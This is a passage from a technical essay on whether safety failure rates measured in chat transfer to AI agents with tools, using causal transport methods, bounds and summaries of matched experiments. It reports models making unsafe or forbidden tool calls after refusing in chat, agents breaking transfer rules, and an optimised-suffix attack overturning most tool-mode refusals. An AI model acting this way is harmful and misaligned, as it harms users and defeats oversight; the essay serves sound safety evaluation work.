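There is a good argument that this diagram does not apply if the chat assistant and the agent have the same weights. A model's output depends on its weights, its context and the random draws used to produce text. If the diagram includes the whole context as a variable, the model's decision is the same function of its inputs in both settings, so it needs no selection node. But the developer would then have to match whole contexts, which is rarely possible because the two settings overlap so little. If the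 diagram includes only the kind of task, the rest of the context is an unrecorded influence on failure that differs between the settings, so the selection node is needed again.

**(d) The path splits into a decision and a catch.** A bad decision by the model causes harm only if nobody catches it in time. Let $D$ be 1 for a bad decision and $H$ be 1 for harm. If harm requires a bad decision, then

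$$P^*(H=1)=P^*(H=1\mid D=1)\sum_z P(D=1\mid z)\,P^*(z).$$

The sum comes from the reweighted chat record, and the factor in front of it comes from agent use. If we treat the 33.1 failures per 100,000 as bad decisions, and assume that 10% go uncaught in chat and 60% in agent use, the agent task mix would produce 3.3 harms per 100,000 with chat's level of checking and 19.9 with the agent's. A developer who recorded only harms in chat and reweighted them by kind of task would estimate 3.3, a sixth of the true figure.

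Splitting the path also reduces the data needed. At 19.9 harms per 100,000, the developer would need about 50,000 agent tasks to see ten harms. It could instead measure the uncaught share by planting mistakes in agent runs, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the users notice. If users missed 60 of 100 planted mistakes, the uncaught share would probably lie between 50% and 70%, or 17 to 23 harms per 100,000, ignoring the uncertainty in the 33.1.

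The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones in both type and subtlety. If users miss half the bad decisions about money and 95% of the rest, the true rate is 17.9 harms per 100,000, because about 91% of bad decisions concern money. A test that planted only programming mistakes would give an estimate of 31.4.

The decision part may still fail to transport. If access to tools triples the failure rate on money tasks, there are 93.1 bad decisions and 55.9 harms per 100,000. In long runs, the two parts also interact. A chat user who corrects an early mistake changes the context for the model's next decision, so in a diagram of the whole run, a difference in catching mistakes at one step affects decisions at later steps. The developer can still use chat evidence for a later decision, but only evidence from contexts like those that agents reach without correction.

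Researchers have only begun to use these methods on language models. Frauen and colleagues propose treating tool calls and retrieved documents as intermediate variables, but say the causal evaluation of agents needs more research. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses whether a technique that makes a model honest on one set of prompts would work on others or in deployment. It finds that researchers who study models' internal workings have largely not adopted the tools for answering such questions.

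### Whether anyone knows the diagram

These diagrams lead to different answers from the same chat record, so the developer has to choose one before using any formula. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that placing selection nodes takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, and that investigators may have only some of that knowledge.

Methods of this kind assume that the investigator has adjusted for everything that both influences the outcome and varies between populations. In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019) consider this assumption reasonable when researchers fully understand how they drew a biased sample, but hard to justify otherwise. They also knew of no published study with a convincing argument that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for something the treatment had changed,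 as in the cholesterol example. The split path relies on a similar intermediate variable, although an agent's log can record a decision more directly than a blood test records the progress of a disease.

The usual reply is that every claim of transfer assumes a diagram, even if nobody draws it. If we quote the raw chat failure rate for agents, we assume that no difference between the two settings affects failure, and if we reweight by topic, we assume diagram (a). Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that researchers prefer to leave such assumptions unstated because explicit ones attract criticism.

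This justifies drawing the diagram but doesn't show that the diagram is correct. The reply also leaves out assumptions that a selection diagram does not express. Suppose a developer gives a new safety instruction to a random half of chats, and it halves the failure rate. The developer might assume that the instruction would also halve the agent rate, whatever that rate is. If agents fail 93.1 times per 100,000 without the instruction, they would fail about 46.6 times with it. The developer must get the 93.1 from agent use, but of the causes of failure that differ between chats and agents, it has to account only for those that change the instruction's relative effect. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue for such assumptions using the example of a trial that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Most people would expect the same result elsewhere, even where unmeasured causes of heart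 disease are more common.

Mehrotra and colleagues show that the variables that need adjustment also depend on the choice of measure. In their hypothetical trial of a programme to prevent cognitive decline, both blood pressure and a gene affect the outcome, but only blood pressure changes how many percentage points the programme reduces the risk by. Adjusting for blood pressure alone is enough to transport the risk difference, but not the ratio of the two risks or the average risk in either group. To know this in advance, an investigator would need assumptions about the form of the relationship that may be hard to defend.

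They also simulated adjusting for more features than necessary. Adjusting for extra causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, while adjusting for features that differed between populations but did not affect the outcome made them less precise without removing any bias. These results suggest that developers should start with the causes of failure rather than the most visible differences between chat and agent logs, such as formatting.

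A developer who has some outcomes from the target setting can test part of a diagram. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict expensive ratings from cheap automated scores, then checks whether its average error is zero on each new system. On 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the predictions passed this check for three variants of the original system but failed it for a deliberately unhelpful one, where the average error was −0.31. A test like this can expose a missing selection node, but it can also miss one if errors in opposite directions cancel out. For rare failures, it would also need thousands of graded agent tasks, as the reweighting calculation showed.

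Another response is to use hierarchical models, which a later section covers. They don't locate the differences, but treat them as variation of unknown size and partly pool the results. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, described the weighted averages common in meta-analysis as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". But to use a selection diagram instead, an investigator must be able to say which mechanisms differ.

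### The same conditions without a diagram

Many medical statisticians state the conditions for transport directly, in terms of *potential outcomes*. A person's potential outcome $Y^a$ is the outcome they would have if they received treatment $a$. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions. Here $S$ is 1 for people in the trial and 0 for people in the target population, and $X$ again stands for features recorded beforehand.

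1. People who receive treatment $a$ have the outcome $Y^a$, and being in the trial affects outcomes only through the treatment.
2. Within the trial, people with the same features have the same average potential outcome whichever treatment they received.
3. Within the trial, people with any given features have some chance of receiving each treatment.
4. People with the same features have the same average potential outcome in the trial and in the target.
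5. Every combination of features found in the target has some chance of occurring in the trial.

Together these give

$$E[Y^a\mid S=0]=E\big[\,E[Y\mid X,S=1,A=a]\;\big|\;S=0\,\big],$$

which is the transport formula in other notation. A good trial secures the second and third conditions by design. Dahabreh and colleagues call the fourth strong and untestable.

The listed conditions apply easily to agents if $A$ is tool access and the chat record replaces the trial. Diagram (b) violates the third condition because no chat request had any chance of receiving tools, and diagram (c) violates the fourth.

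The first condition can fail even in medicine. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that randomly assigned people to be asked for informed consent or not, then gave all of them a placebo. Those who had not been asked reported better sleep, so taking part in a trial can itself change the results. Such effects are hard to identify when researchers randomise only the treatment. Similarly, a chat product's instructions or its users' expectations may affect failures in ways that an experiment on tools alone would not reveal.

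When the features precede the treatment, the two approaches lead to the same calculation. They differ in whether the investigator derives the fourth condition from a selection diagram or assumes it. *Extending inferences from a cluster randomized trial to a target population* (2022) assumes it in order to concentrate on data analysis. Assuming the condition commits the investigator to less, because many diagrams imply it. A diagram is more useful for judging whether the condition is plausible, since it breaks one abstract statement into claims about particular causes. The vague-instructions example would be easy to miss in the potential-outcomes version. Diagrams also handle variables on the causal path, which the 2018 conditions leave out.

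### When only part of the answer transports

The complete algorithm returns either a formula or a failure. *Partial transportability* is the problem of finding the range of answers that remain possible after a failure. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) search over all the causal models that fit both the source data and the selection diagram, and report the worst result for the target. They estimate the factors that transport from the source data and search only over the rest. More source data does not remove the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from mechanisms that the source does not share with the target.

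One simulation compares three ways of predicting an outcome. A predictor that relied partly on an unstable feature was wrong 1% and 4% of the time in two source settings, but 49% of the time in the target. Its error could have reached about 90% in another target consistent with the diagram. A predictor that used only direct causes of the outcome was wrong 20% of the time in every setting. The best predictor used an effect of the outcome that was produced by a stable mechanism, and it was wrong 3% to 5% of the time. Low error in the source settings was therefore a poor guide to error in the target, and the common advice to rely only on causes did not produce the most accurate predictor.

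*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines a quantity as partially transportable if the available evidence confines it to a range narrower than 0 to 1. The split path meets this definition even if the developer knows nothing about how often agents' mistakes go uncaught. The uncaught share lies between 0 and 1, so the harm rate lies between 0 and 33.1 per 100,000. With diagrams (b) and (c), the chat record does not narrow the range unless the developer assumes a limit on how much tools or the changed mechanism can affect the harm rate.

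A wide range can be enough for a decision. Park and Lee use bounds from other settings to discard options before trying them. If one agent design causes at most 33.1 harms per 100,000 and another causes at least 50, the developer can reject the second without knowing either rate exactly. Their guarantee requires valid bounds, so a selection node missing from the diagram could lead the developer to reject the safer design.

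## Whether models behave alike when the same request comes with tools

Researchers can test the covariate shift assumption by giving the same model the same requests with and without tools. If the failure rate changes, the kind of request is not s-admissible on its own.

To isolate the effect of tools, researchers have to keep the wording of the requests and the definition of failure the same with and without tools. They also have to repeat the chat condition, because a model may answer the same request differently the second time. None of the experiments below does all of this.

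### The same requests in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each harmful request has a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used fixed rules to classify tool calls as unsafe, for example if a call requested protected data or left out a required approval. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

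The table shows the results for 384 harmful requests per model, without the extra pressure. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
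| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% | 24% |

The study's main result, the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal, does not by itself show that tools raise the failure rate. Suppose a model fails on a random 30% of harmful requests each time it is tested, with or without tools. It will fail on 30% of the requests it previously refused, even though tools have no effect. To rule this out, researchers would have to retest the model on the refused requests in chat, with similar changes of wording.

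If we compare the overall rates instead, only Qwen and Llama failed more often with tools than in chat. The other three models failed less often, but the two rates measure different outcomes. A chat reply counts as a failure if it does not decline the request. A run with tools counts as a failure only if the model makes an unsafe call, so harmful advice given without a call counts as safe. Every tool call Command R made on a harmful request was unsafe, but its failure rate was low because it called tools on only 11% of those requests.

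The last two columns are more encouraging for transfer, because every model made unsafe calls less often on requests it had refused in chat than on requests it had not. The gap is widest for Llama, at 23% against 48%, and for Qwen and Command R it could be due to chance. So chat behaviour gives some information about which requests are risky for an agent, even when it is a poor guide to how often the agent fails.

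The tool prompts also ask for particular tools, which the chat prompts never mention, so Gupta and colleagues cannot tell how much of the difference comes from having tools and how much from the change in wording. Extra pressure raised the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) used identical prompts with and without tools to ask Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to move money in a simulated bank. The bank had a $1,000 limit per transfer and a rule against splitting larger transfers. The 1,500 runs used ordinary business requests, some ambiguous, complicated, urgent or backed by a claim of authority. With tools, Llama broke the rules in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the type of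 request, and Mistral in 0% to 76%.

The models could not make transfers in the chat condition because they had no tools, so it tested only whether their text complied with the policy. In the results, Llama's text complied perfectly but Mistral's did not, although the abstract reports perfect compliance for both. Mistral's text broke the policy on 2% of requests that claimed authority, 18% of complicated requests, 18% of urgent ones and none of the plain ones. With tools, Mistral's rate rose to 26% for claims of authority and 57% for complicated requests, but did not change for urgent or plain ones.

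This experiment also separates attempted from completed violations. The bank blocked forbidden transfers in half of the tool runs and let them through in the other half. For Llama on complicated requests, Yu and colleagues report that 82% of runs contained an attempt and 41% a completed violation, and they conclude that blocking hides about half of the problem. The halving may be an artefact of counting blocked runs in the completion rate. They report 100 runs, presumably 50 with blocking and 50 without. If 41 of the 50 unblocked runs ended in a violation, the rate would be 82% of the unblocked runs but 41% of all 100. Llama would then have attempted violations equally often with and without blocking.

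That reading would fit *Mind the GAP*, which found no detectable change in how often models attempted forbidden tool calls when software blocked those calls. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about 10 percentage points.

### Separating the tools from the wording

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* comes closest to isolating the effect of tools. The researchers took requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful agent tasks, and varied only the surrounding instructions and the tools. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that eight open models refused under four of the conditions.

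| Model | Plain chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in words | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
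| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Telling a model to behave as an agent made little difference to its refusal rate while it had no tools. Showing it the tools lowered the rate by 6 to 39 percentage points compared with plain chat, even though the instructions told it to answer in words. When the instructions told it to act, the rate was 15.5 to 84.4 points below the chat level.

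These are the clearest signs of a conditional shift, but the study's change of grader, mentioned earlier, happened at the same step as the tools were added. A program that searches only for tool calls would miss a harmful answer written in prose, which would make the fall in refusals look too small. However, the study does not rule out that differences in grading and in the surrounding text account for part of the fall.

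Models that refuse harmful requests about equally often in chat can also behave very differently with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of harmful requests in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 10% and Gemma 78%. Llama's failure rate rose about 15-fold and Gemma's about 3.4-fold. Ministral's only doubled, while gpt-oss's rose about 100-fold, from 0.2% to 20.6%. A developer could not convert chat rates to agent rates with a single multiplier taken from other models.

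### Recognising harm without refusing

In the same study, the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests when tools were present, which is some evidence against the explanation that models with tools fail to notice that a request is harmful. The study measured the average difference in activity between the two kinds of request in chat, then used it to score requests made with tools. The scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

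The internal harm signal had to be stronger for models to refuse a request with tools than in chat. Refusal rates differed most for the third of harmful requests with the weakest signal, where they were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. This matters for ordinary use, where borderline requests are probably more common than blatant ones.

The shared-weights argument for transfer therefore holds only in part. The internal signal that a request is harmful carries over, but the same weights produce a different threshold for refusing when tools are present. The neurons that contribute to the signal also differ somewhat. In seven of the eight models, switching off the neurons that mattered most in one setting weakened the signal there more than switching off the neurons that mattered most in the other setting. Refusals with tools were also easier to overturn. An automated attack that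 adds optimised text to a prompt broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals with tools and 8% of its refusals in chat, within the same number of steps.

Gupta and colleagues studied a similar internal signal as a possible *mediator*, a variable through which tools might cause unsafe calls. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. A signal can predict failures without causing them, so during runs with tools the researchers overwrote the signal with its value from the matching chat prompt.

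If tools caused unsafe calls only by weakening this signal, restoring it should have removed the whole increase. Restoring it removed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. The Command R and Gemma figures each come from fewer than 40 unsafe calls. In most of the runs that became safe, the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

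The intervention changed one direction of activity at one layer, and refusal may depend on several, so a fuller set of internal measurements might still account for the difference. For now, a developer who recorded this signal in both settings and reweighted by it would probably still get the agent rate wrong. The concern is greatest for Llama, because tools did not measurably weaken its signal. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was also 29% in the main comparison but 61% in the sample for this intervention, a bigger difference than the one between chat and tools.

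An earlier study, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between knowledge and action without looking inside the models. It used the same 328 simulated agent runs for three tests. The first asked models whether a short description of an action was risky, and the second asked whether the full record of the run was risky. The third placed the models in the run just before the risky step and let them continue. The models recognised over 98% of the risks in the descriptions and 78% on average in the full records, but they continued safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

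These figures exaggerate the gap in two ways. The researchers chose runs in which agents had already done something risky, which partly explains the low scores on the third test. And every case in the first test was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Still, the knowledge was useful, because the share of safe continuations rose to between 45% and 80% when the same model checked its own proposed actions from a short description. A plain safety instruction also raised GPT-4o from 9% to 54%.

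### Studies with no chat condition

Several well-known results do not compare chat with agent use. *Mind the GAP* tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs across six regulated fields. Tools were available in every run, although Gupta and colleagues describe the study as having posed each request both in plain chat and with tools. Its title says that text safety does not transfer to tool calls, but its main measure counts runs in which the model refused in its final text and also attempted a forbidden call.

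When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) accompanied a forbidden tool call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures do not show what either model would have done in chat. The study scored the text written after the tool calls had finished, so a model would count as both refusing and violating if it looked up private data, which it could not have done in chat, and then declined to reveal it.

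*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a rougher comparison. Government testers from eight countries and the European Commission gave two models 156 agent tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. The models passed 46% and 23% on average. An earlier exercise with conversational tasks had pass rates of up to about 99%, and its weakest category had a higher pass rate than the best agent results.

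Seah and colleagues warn that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, and treat the contrast as a hint about the direction of the difference. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing or by misusing a tool. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent misused a tool, so some of the gap reflects incompetence. The testers also turned some chat questions about how to do something into instructions to do it, which changed the request as well as the setting.

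*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) reports unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks where an agent reached a point at which it could do harm. The study has no chat baseline, so this shows only that agents fail often on hard tests. The results also suggest that chat evidence could become less relevant as models improve. Between 35% and 49% of runs broke down before the dangerous point, often because the agent could not navigate a website or log in. A more capable agent would reach that point more often, so it could cause more harm per task even if its judgement stayed the same.

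### Instructions, earlier tasks and software

The failure rate for the same request also varies a great deal within agent use. In *Mind the GAP*, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool call in 31% of runs when the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to the model) was neutral. Adding a short safety reminder raised this share to 73%, while encouraging tool use lowered it to 16%. The corresponding shares for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 80%, 95% and 74%. Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With neutral instructions, Claude made no tool call at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

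Gupta and colleagues found that a safety reminder lowered the rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama, and from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Part of any difference between a developer's chat product and its agent product may therefore come from their system prompts, which the developer can record and test. But a chat record collected under one prompt may be weak evidence about an agent that runs under another.

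Where a request comes in a session also matters. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models the same 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tool tasks. All seven became safer, by 9 to 52 percentage points, as the number of earlier tasks rose. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 6% of the harmful requests when they opened a session, 39% after one ordinary task, and 58% after twenty. The earlier requests seemed to matter more than the models' own responses to them, since most of the models still became much safer when the researchers replaced those responses with unrelated text.

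Most experiments that compare chat with tools put the harmful request first, when agents are least safe, so they may overstate the gap for requests that arrive later in a session. Llama-3.1-8B had both the largest gain from earlier tasks and the largest fall in refusals on AgentHarm. Sun and colleagues found that earlier tasks made agents safer on AgentHarm as well, by 23 points on average. However, they had no chat condition, and chat refusals might also become more common after ordinary conversation. Their result concerns a series of separate harmless tasks, so it does not conflict with the finding that agents on one long task break constraints they received many turns earlier. A malicious user can also avoid the effect of earlier tasks by opening a new session.

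The same model can also behave differently in different agent software. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran coding agents on the same tasks under several *harnesses*, the programs that pass tool calls and results between a model and a computer. Tasks more often ended in harm under one harness but not another when the model was stronger. Under one harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks, but attacks on them succeeded at rates that differed by 39.3 percentage points. These models are much newer than those in most of the matched experiments, so the variation has not disappeared as models have become more capable.

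A developer who finds that chat evidence does not carry over should therefore not assume that evidence from just any agent will. Data from a coding agent with a particular harness and system prompt may need its own adjustment before it supports a claim about an agent that manages email.

### Results that favour transfer

In the largest experiment, two common agent designs had little average effect on safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside a *scaffold*, which is software that structures how a model works on a task. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and analysed 60,112 answers. In one scaffold, the model could reason in steps and use simple tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer. Each scaffold lowered the average safety score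 by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two conditions equivalent.

A third scaffold split each question into parts and lowered the score by 7.3 points. Much of this drop seems to come from the test format, because the split removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. Changing the format without any scaffold moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the study's benchmarks. Some other apparent failures of transfer may also arise because the two tests measure different things.

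This is good evidence that wrapping a model in agent software need not change its answers much, but it is weaker evidence about harmful actions, because the benchmarks scored text for bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal. The tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and models called them in only about a quarter of the runs where they were available. The averages also combine very different effects. On the flattery benchmark, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

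A margin of 2 percentage points is also very wide for rare failures. In the worked example, tools raise the failure rate on money requests from 100 to 300 per 100,000, an increase of only 0.2 percentage points. Two settings could therefore count as equivalent by Gringras's standard even if one had three times the failure rate of the other.

Another argument for transfer is that the most alarming matched results come from small or old models. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, and no model in the two studies of internal signals has more than 70 billion parameters. *Tool Mediation* also switched off extended reasoning where possible, although current agents usually reason before they act. Its two Gemma 4 models lost far fewer refusals than Llama-3.1-8B. Developers may since have trained their models to refuse harmful actions as well as harmful text.

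This is plausible, but greater capability alone does not seem to be enough. Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and the gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen made the most unsafe calls after a chat refusal, and the 7-billion-parameter Command R made the fewest. The studies of frontier models described here do not resolve this either, because they lack either a chat condition or harmful actions.

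### From harmful test requests to ordinary use

The assumption of equal failure rates looks false for small and medium open models facing plainly harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation*, all eight models refused less often when the same request text came with tools, and for most of them the drop is too large to blame on grading alone. A cautious developer should expect its own model to refuse less often with tools too, until its tests show otherwise.

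The size of the shift in ordinary use is much less certain. To see why, suppose 2% of the fictitious developer's money requests are harmful, and the model complies with 5% of those and never fails on the rest. Its failure rate on money requests is then 100 per 100,000, as in the worked example. If tools multiplied its failures on harmful requests by 3.4, as they did for Gemma-4-12B, the rate would rise to 340 per 100,000. With Llama-3.1-8B's 15-fold increase, it would rise to about 1,500.

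Suppose instead that only 0.2% of money requests are harmful and that the model goes along with half of them. The chat failure rate is again 100 per 100,000, but tools could at most double it, because the model would then be going along with every harmful request. Since the chat failure rate is the same in both cases, the developer has to know what makes up that rate before applying any multiplier from an experiment.

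Many agent failures also begin with a harmless request, as when an agent asked to free some disk space deletes backups. Most of the matched experiments do not cover these failures, because they use requests that the model should decline outright. The bank transfers in Yu and colleagues are an exception, and there the effect ranged from zero to 85 points. None of the matched experiments follows an agent through hundreds of steps, and researchers wrote or selected the requests. Replaying real traffic, which a later section covers, gives a more natural sample.

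A developer can still learn a lot from a small matched test on its own model. About 140 harmful requests in each condition, with and without tools, would give it about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%. In the earlier calculation, detecting the same tripling in ordinary agent use required nearly 9,000 graded tasks. The small test should use the same wording and system prompt in both conditions, repeat the chat condition, and count the same event in both, such as whether the model produced the harmful command.

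## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when the assumptions may fail

A developer may doubt that chat covers everything its agents do, or that each kind of case fails at the same rate in both settings. Wang and colleagues note that medical researchers, too, often extrapolate between populations without knowing how similar they are. The developer can drop the doubtful assumption and report every agent failure rate that the data still allow. Or it can keep its estimate and calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. In the examples below, the fictitious developer wants to claim that its agents fail fewer than 100 times per 100,000 tasks.

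### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that 20% of agent tasks have no counterpart in chat, and that the reweighted chat record gives a failure rate of 33.1 per 100,000 for the other 80%. Write $q$ for the uncovered share, $r_c$ for the failure rate on covered tasks and $r_u$ for the rate on uncovered ones. The overall rate is

$$P^*(Y=1)=(1-q)\,r_c+q\,r_u.$$

The developer knows nothing about $r_u$ except that it lies between 0 and 1. The overall rate is 0.8 × 33.1, or about 26.5 per 100,000, if none of the uncovered tasks fail, and just over 20% if all of them do.

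These are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the approach to his 1989 paper on missing data and notes that the width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) applies the same bounds to cases that the source could never have produced.

More chat data would make the 26.5 more precise, but the two ends would stay 20 percentage points apart even with infinitely many chats. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes this kind of problem from a shortage of data, because only data of a different and better type can reduce it. Here that means graded outcomes from the uncovered agent tasks.

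Bounds like these can be useful when the outcome is a rating. If 20% of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are missing, the bounds on the average are only 0.8 points apart. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used such bounds to estimate how much expertise reviewers would have if papers were assigned differently. It replaced the missing ratings first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest, and added a confidence interval to account for sampling error.

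For rare failures the bounds are almost useless, because the worst-case failure rate is thousands of times higher than any rate the developer expects. To keep the upper bound below 100 per 100,000, the uncovered share of tasks would have to be under 0.07%, or about one task in 1,500. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up as too conservative.

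### Assumptions about the uncovered tasks

The developer can narrow the range by assuming something about $r_u$, at a price. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes Manski's principle that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. It therefore helps to look for the weakest assumption that still supports the claim. In this example, the overall rate stays below 100 per 100,000 as long as

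$$r_u<\frac{100-26.5}{0.2}\approx 368\ \text{per 100,000},$$

which is about 11 times the rate on covered tasks.

The developer could test this directly. By the rule of three, about 815 uncovered tasks in a row without a failure would put $r_u$ below 368 with 95% confidence. To support the same overall claim from agent tasks alone, the developer would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure. The chat record therefore saves about 2,200 test tasks, if covariate shift holds for the covered tasks and the 33.1 is accurate.

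An analyst can also assume that the failure rate changes gradually. Suppose chat covers contexts with up to five tool results, and each further result adds at most 5 failures per 100,000. A task with 50 results would then fail at most 258 times per 100,000, within the limit of 368. But the chat record offers evidence of how fast the rate rises only up to five results. The assumption is also hard to apply to permissions, since an agent either can or cannot send email.

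Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, splits the error from missing groups into the same two parts, the share of the target that is missing and how differently that share responds. Huang's example is a cash-transfer experiment in northern Uganda that included only people who had applied for a grant and passed a screening. The grants increased vocational training by 337 hours among participants. Reweighting by characteristics such as age and education lowered the estimate to 207 hours for the region as a whole. But everyone in the experiment had been motivated enough to apply, so no weights could make them represent people who would not have applied. Huang considers gaps like this potentially more harmful than unmeasured differences, because researchers cannot fix them by recording more about each participant.

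Trimming the uncovered tasks would avoid the problem, but it would also narrow the claim to the covered tasks. Huang instead suggests that researchers treat a group they have data on as if it were missing, to see how large the error could be. In the worked example, money tasks fail 100 times per 100,000 and all other agent tasks fail 4.4 times per 100,000, a ratio of about 23. If the uncovered tasks were riskier than the covered ones by the same factor, the overall rate would be about 176 per 100,000. The claim holds at a factor of 11 but not at 23, so the developer should not make it without testing some uncovered tasks.

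### The tipping point for a change in failure rates

Now suppose that chat covers every kind of agent task, as in the original worked example, but that the failure rates may differ. Let the true agent rate be $G$ times the transported rate, meaning the 33.1 per 100,000 that the developer calculated from chat. The claim fails when

$$G\ge\frac{100}{33.1}\approx 3.$$

The failure rates are probably not equal. This calculation replaces the question of whether they are equal with whether agents fail more than three times as often as the chat record predicts, but it does not estimate $G$.

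The tipping point also has to allow for sampling error. The estimate of 33.1 per 100,000 is based on about ten failures among money requests, and its 95% interval is roughly 17 to 58 per 100,000. At the upper end, the claim would fail at $G=1.7$, which a cautious developer should use as the tipping point.

The failure rate may change by different factors for different kinds of case. The table shows how much the rate for one kind would have to rise, if the others stayed the same, to bring the overall rate to 100 per 100,000.

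| Kind of case | Contribution to the estimate, per 100,000 | Increase that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and questions | 0.1 | 670-fold |
| Programming | 3 | 23-fold |
| Money, accounts or personal records | 30 | 3.2-fold |

The developer should therefore concentrate its tests on money tasks. If tools triple the failure rate on those tasks, as assumed earlier, the overall rate is 93.1 and the claim is only just true.

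### How published methods describe an unmeasured difference

Medical statisticians have developed several versions of this calculation for generalising trials. They differ mainly in how they express the unmeasured difference.

The simplest sensitivity analysis adds or subtracts an amount from the estimate. In *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019) define a *bias function* as the difference in average outcome between people with the same recorded features inside and outside the trial. They tested the method on two centres from a hepatitis C trial, chosen because the treatment seemed to affect patients' platelet counts very differently in each. They judged which differences were plausible by looking at all ten centres in the trial, where average counts after treatment differed by up to about 40 units in treated patients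 and 56 in untreated ones. They then let the treatment effect differ between the two centres by up to 60 units in either direction. A difference of 25 to 30 units was enough to reverse the estimated effect.

Adding a constant works better for platelet counts than for rates of rare failures. To reach the limit of 100 per 100,000, the developer would have to add 66.9 per 100,000 to the failure rate for every kind of case. That would multiply the rate for writing by 68 but the rate for money by only 1.7.

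For yes-or-no outcomes, Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, multiply the odds instead. If a kind of case fails with probability $p$ in the source, its probability in the target is

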